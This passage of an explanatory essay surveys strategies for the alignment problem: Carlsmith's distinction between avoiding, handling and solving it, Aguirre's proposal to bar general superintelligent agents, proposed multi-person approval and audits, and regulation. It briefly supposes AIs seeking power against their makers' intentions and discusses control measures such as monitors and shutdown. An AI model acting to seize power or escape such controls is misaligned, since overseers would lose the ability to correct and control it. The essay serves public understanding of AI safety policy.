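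The same discussion included a political objection. After the act, the AI's owners would have an extremely powerful system that obeyed human orders, and many governments would want to seize it. International relations might also become very unstable, because one group had used force without anyone's consent. Even planning such an act could be dangerous, since rivals who suspected it would have a reason to strike or to build their own system sooner. Defenders can reply that waiting may be worse if a hostile superintelligence is otherwise likely. But to make that argument, they need to be confident about both the danger and their own ability to control the system.

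### Avoiding, handling and solving the problem

Much of the disagreement is about what would count as success. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts with two goals. One is to prevent a loss of control, in which AIs that seek power against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. The other is to have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, which requires only that some people could obtain them safely, whether or not they choose to.

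Carlsmith calls it "victory" if people achieve both goals, and "costly non-failure" if they keep control but give up the benefits. He then distinguishes three ways of keeping control:

| | Do people build superintelligent agents? | Can they safely use the agents' main abilities? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding the problem | No | Does not arise | People rely on narrow systems and non-agentic predictors |
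| Handling it | Yes | No | People let the agent do only mathematics in a sealed environment |
| Solving it | Yes | Yes, and they also have access to the main benefits | Agents work safely on medicine, engineering and AI research |

Bounded systems can therefore belong to different strategies for dealing with the alignment problem. AlphaFold and the Scientist AI help people avoid the problem, but a genie with general abilities doesn't, because building one means building a superintelligent agent. If the genie's owners can trust it with only a few kinds of task, they are handling the problem. They may have solved it if they can safely use the genie for most kinds of task.

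Carlsmith suggests that people might get the main benefits of superintelligence without building a fully general one, by using non-agentic systems, agents with uneven abilities, or agents that are only somewhat better than people but run very fast. This is more plausible where experiments or construction cause most of the delay, as in Luuk's model, because additional intelligence would save less time.

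Carlsmith most wants benefits that would help people manage the arrival of advanced AI, such as safer designs for the next generation and better cooperation between governments. He also thinks an AI need not share all of people's values to supply the main benefits. Limits on its options, rules such as "don't lie", and the ability to shut it down may be enough. This supports much of the case for bounded systems, although Carlsmith mostly writes about solving the alignment problem. He thinks developers may build superintelligent agents quite soon, even if avoiding them would have been better.

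Solving the problem, in Carlsmith's sense, wouldn't settle what happens next. One company could have a safe superintelligence while a less careful rival was about to lose control of its own. The safe system might help stabilise the situation, but Carlsmith finds some ways of doing this frightening too, such as large amounts of top-down control. He thinks people working on alignment today should aim to leave others in a good position to decide the future, with safe and very capable help, rather than try to settle it all in advance.

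### Permitting tools and barring general agents

Governments could try to use laws to keep developers from building fully general superintelligence. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is autonomous, general and more intelligent than people, while encouraging tools that help people do more. Aguirre compares this policy to existing restrictions on nuclear technology and human bioengineering. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, also favours tools over AGI.

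Aguirre wants strict global limits that would keep AI's general ability at roughly the human level. The industry could still process far more data than people can and automate work that nobody wants to do. He thinks these limits would require less international cooperation than one might expect. Humanity could decide to go further later, if it had strong guarantees of safety and had discussed the question widely.

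The proposal would replace many separate decisions with a common rule, which the calculation about ten organisations suggests is necessary. It also places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build a more dangerous system. But it is difficult to write a rule that covers what people do with a model after its release. A company could legally sell a non-agentic predictor, and a customer could turn it into an agent with a short script. Inspectors may be able to find a huge data centre, but not every such script. A law would therefore have to limit the models' abilities as well as what companies connect them to.

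Luuk's recommendations are less sweeping. He wants governments to audit what AI systems can do when connected to important infrastructure, and to require several people to approve the most critical actions, using physical devices such as security keys. These rules would allow very intelligent systems to exist but make it harder for them to act. They offer little protection against a developer who ignores them.

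The leading laboratories are mostly building general agents. In early 2025, Bagiński wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were not interested in systems whose safety came from being bounded. OpenAI and Anthropic have since used large numbers of agents for their own research, and Microsoft's models have become more general since it announced its plan for a humanist superintelligence. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the push for agents to customer demand. The companies use bounds, such as monitors and restrictions on internet access, mainly to make general systems safer. Bagiński hopes they would change their minds if a bounded system were nearly as profitable as a general one.

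Governments have mostly regulated general systems without banning them. Genewein and colleagues describe special requirements for models that use a lot of computing power, compulsory tests before release, and reports of serious incidents. Some of these rules are in force and others are still in development. None would require a company to build a tool instead of an agent.

Genewein and colleagues consider a deliberate slowdown plausible but doubt that countries will agree on common rules. A country that restricts AI alone may fear losing economic or military power, and developers may move to places with weaker rules. Slowing down could also delay advances in medicine. However, surveys suggest that the public strongly supports regulation even if it postpones some benefits, and a significant fraction of AI researchers favour slower progress. Genewein and colleagues think that a large accident,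 or a convincing near miss, could make further steps towards superintelligence politically impossible even if engineers knew how to take them.
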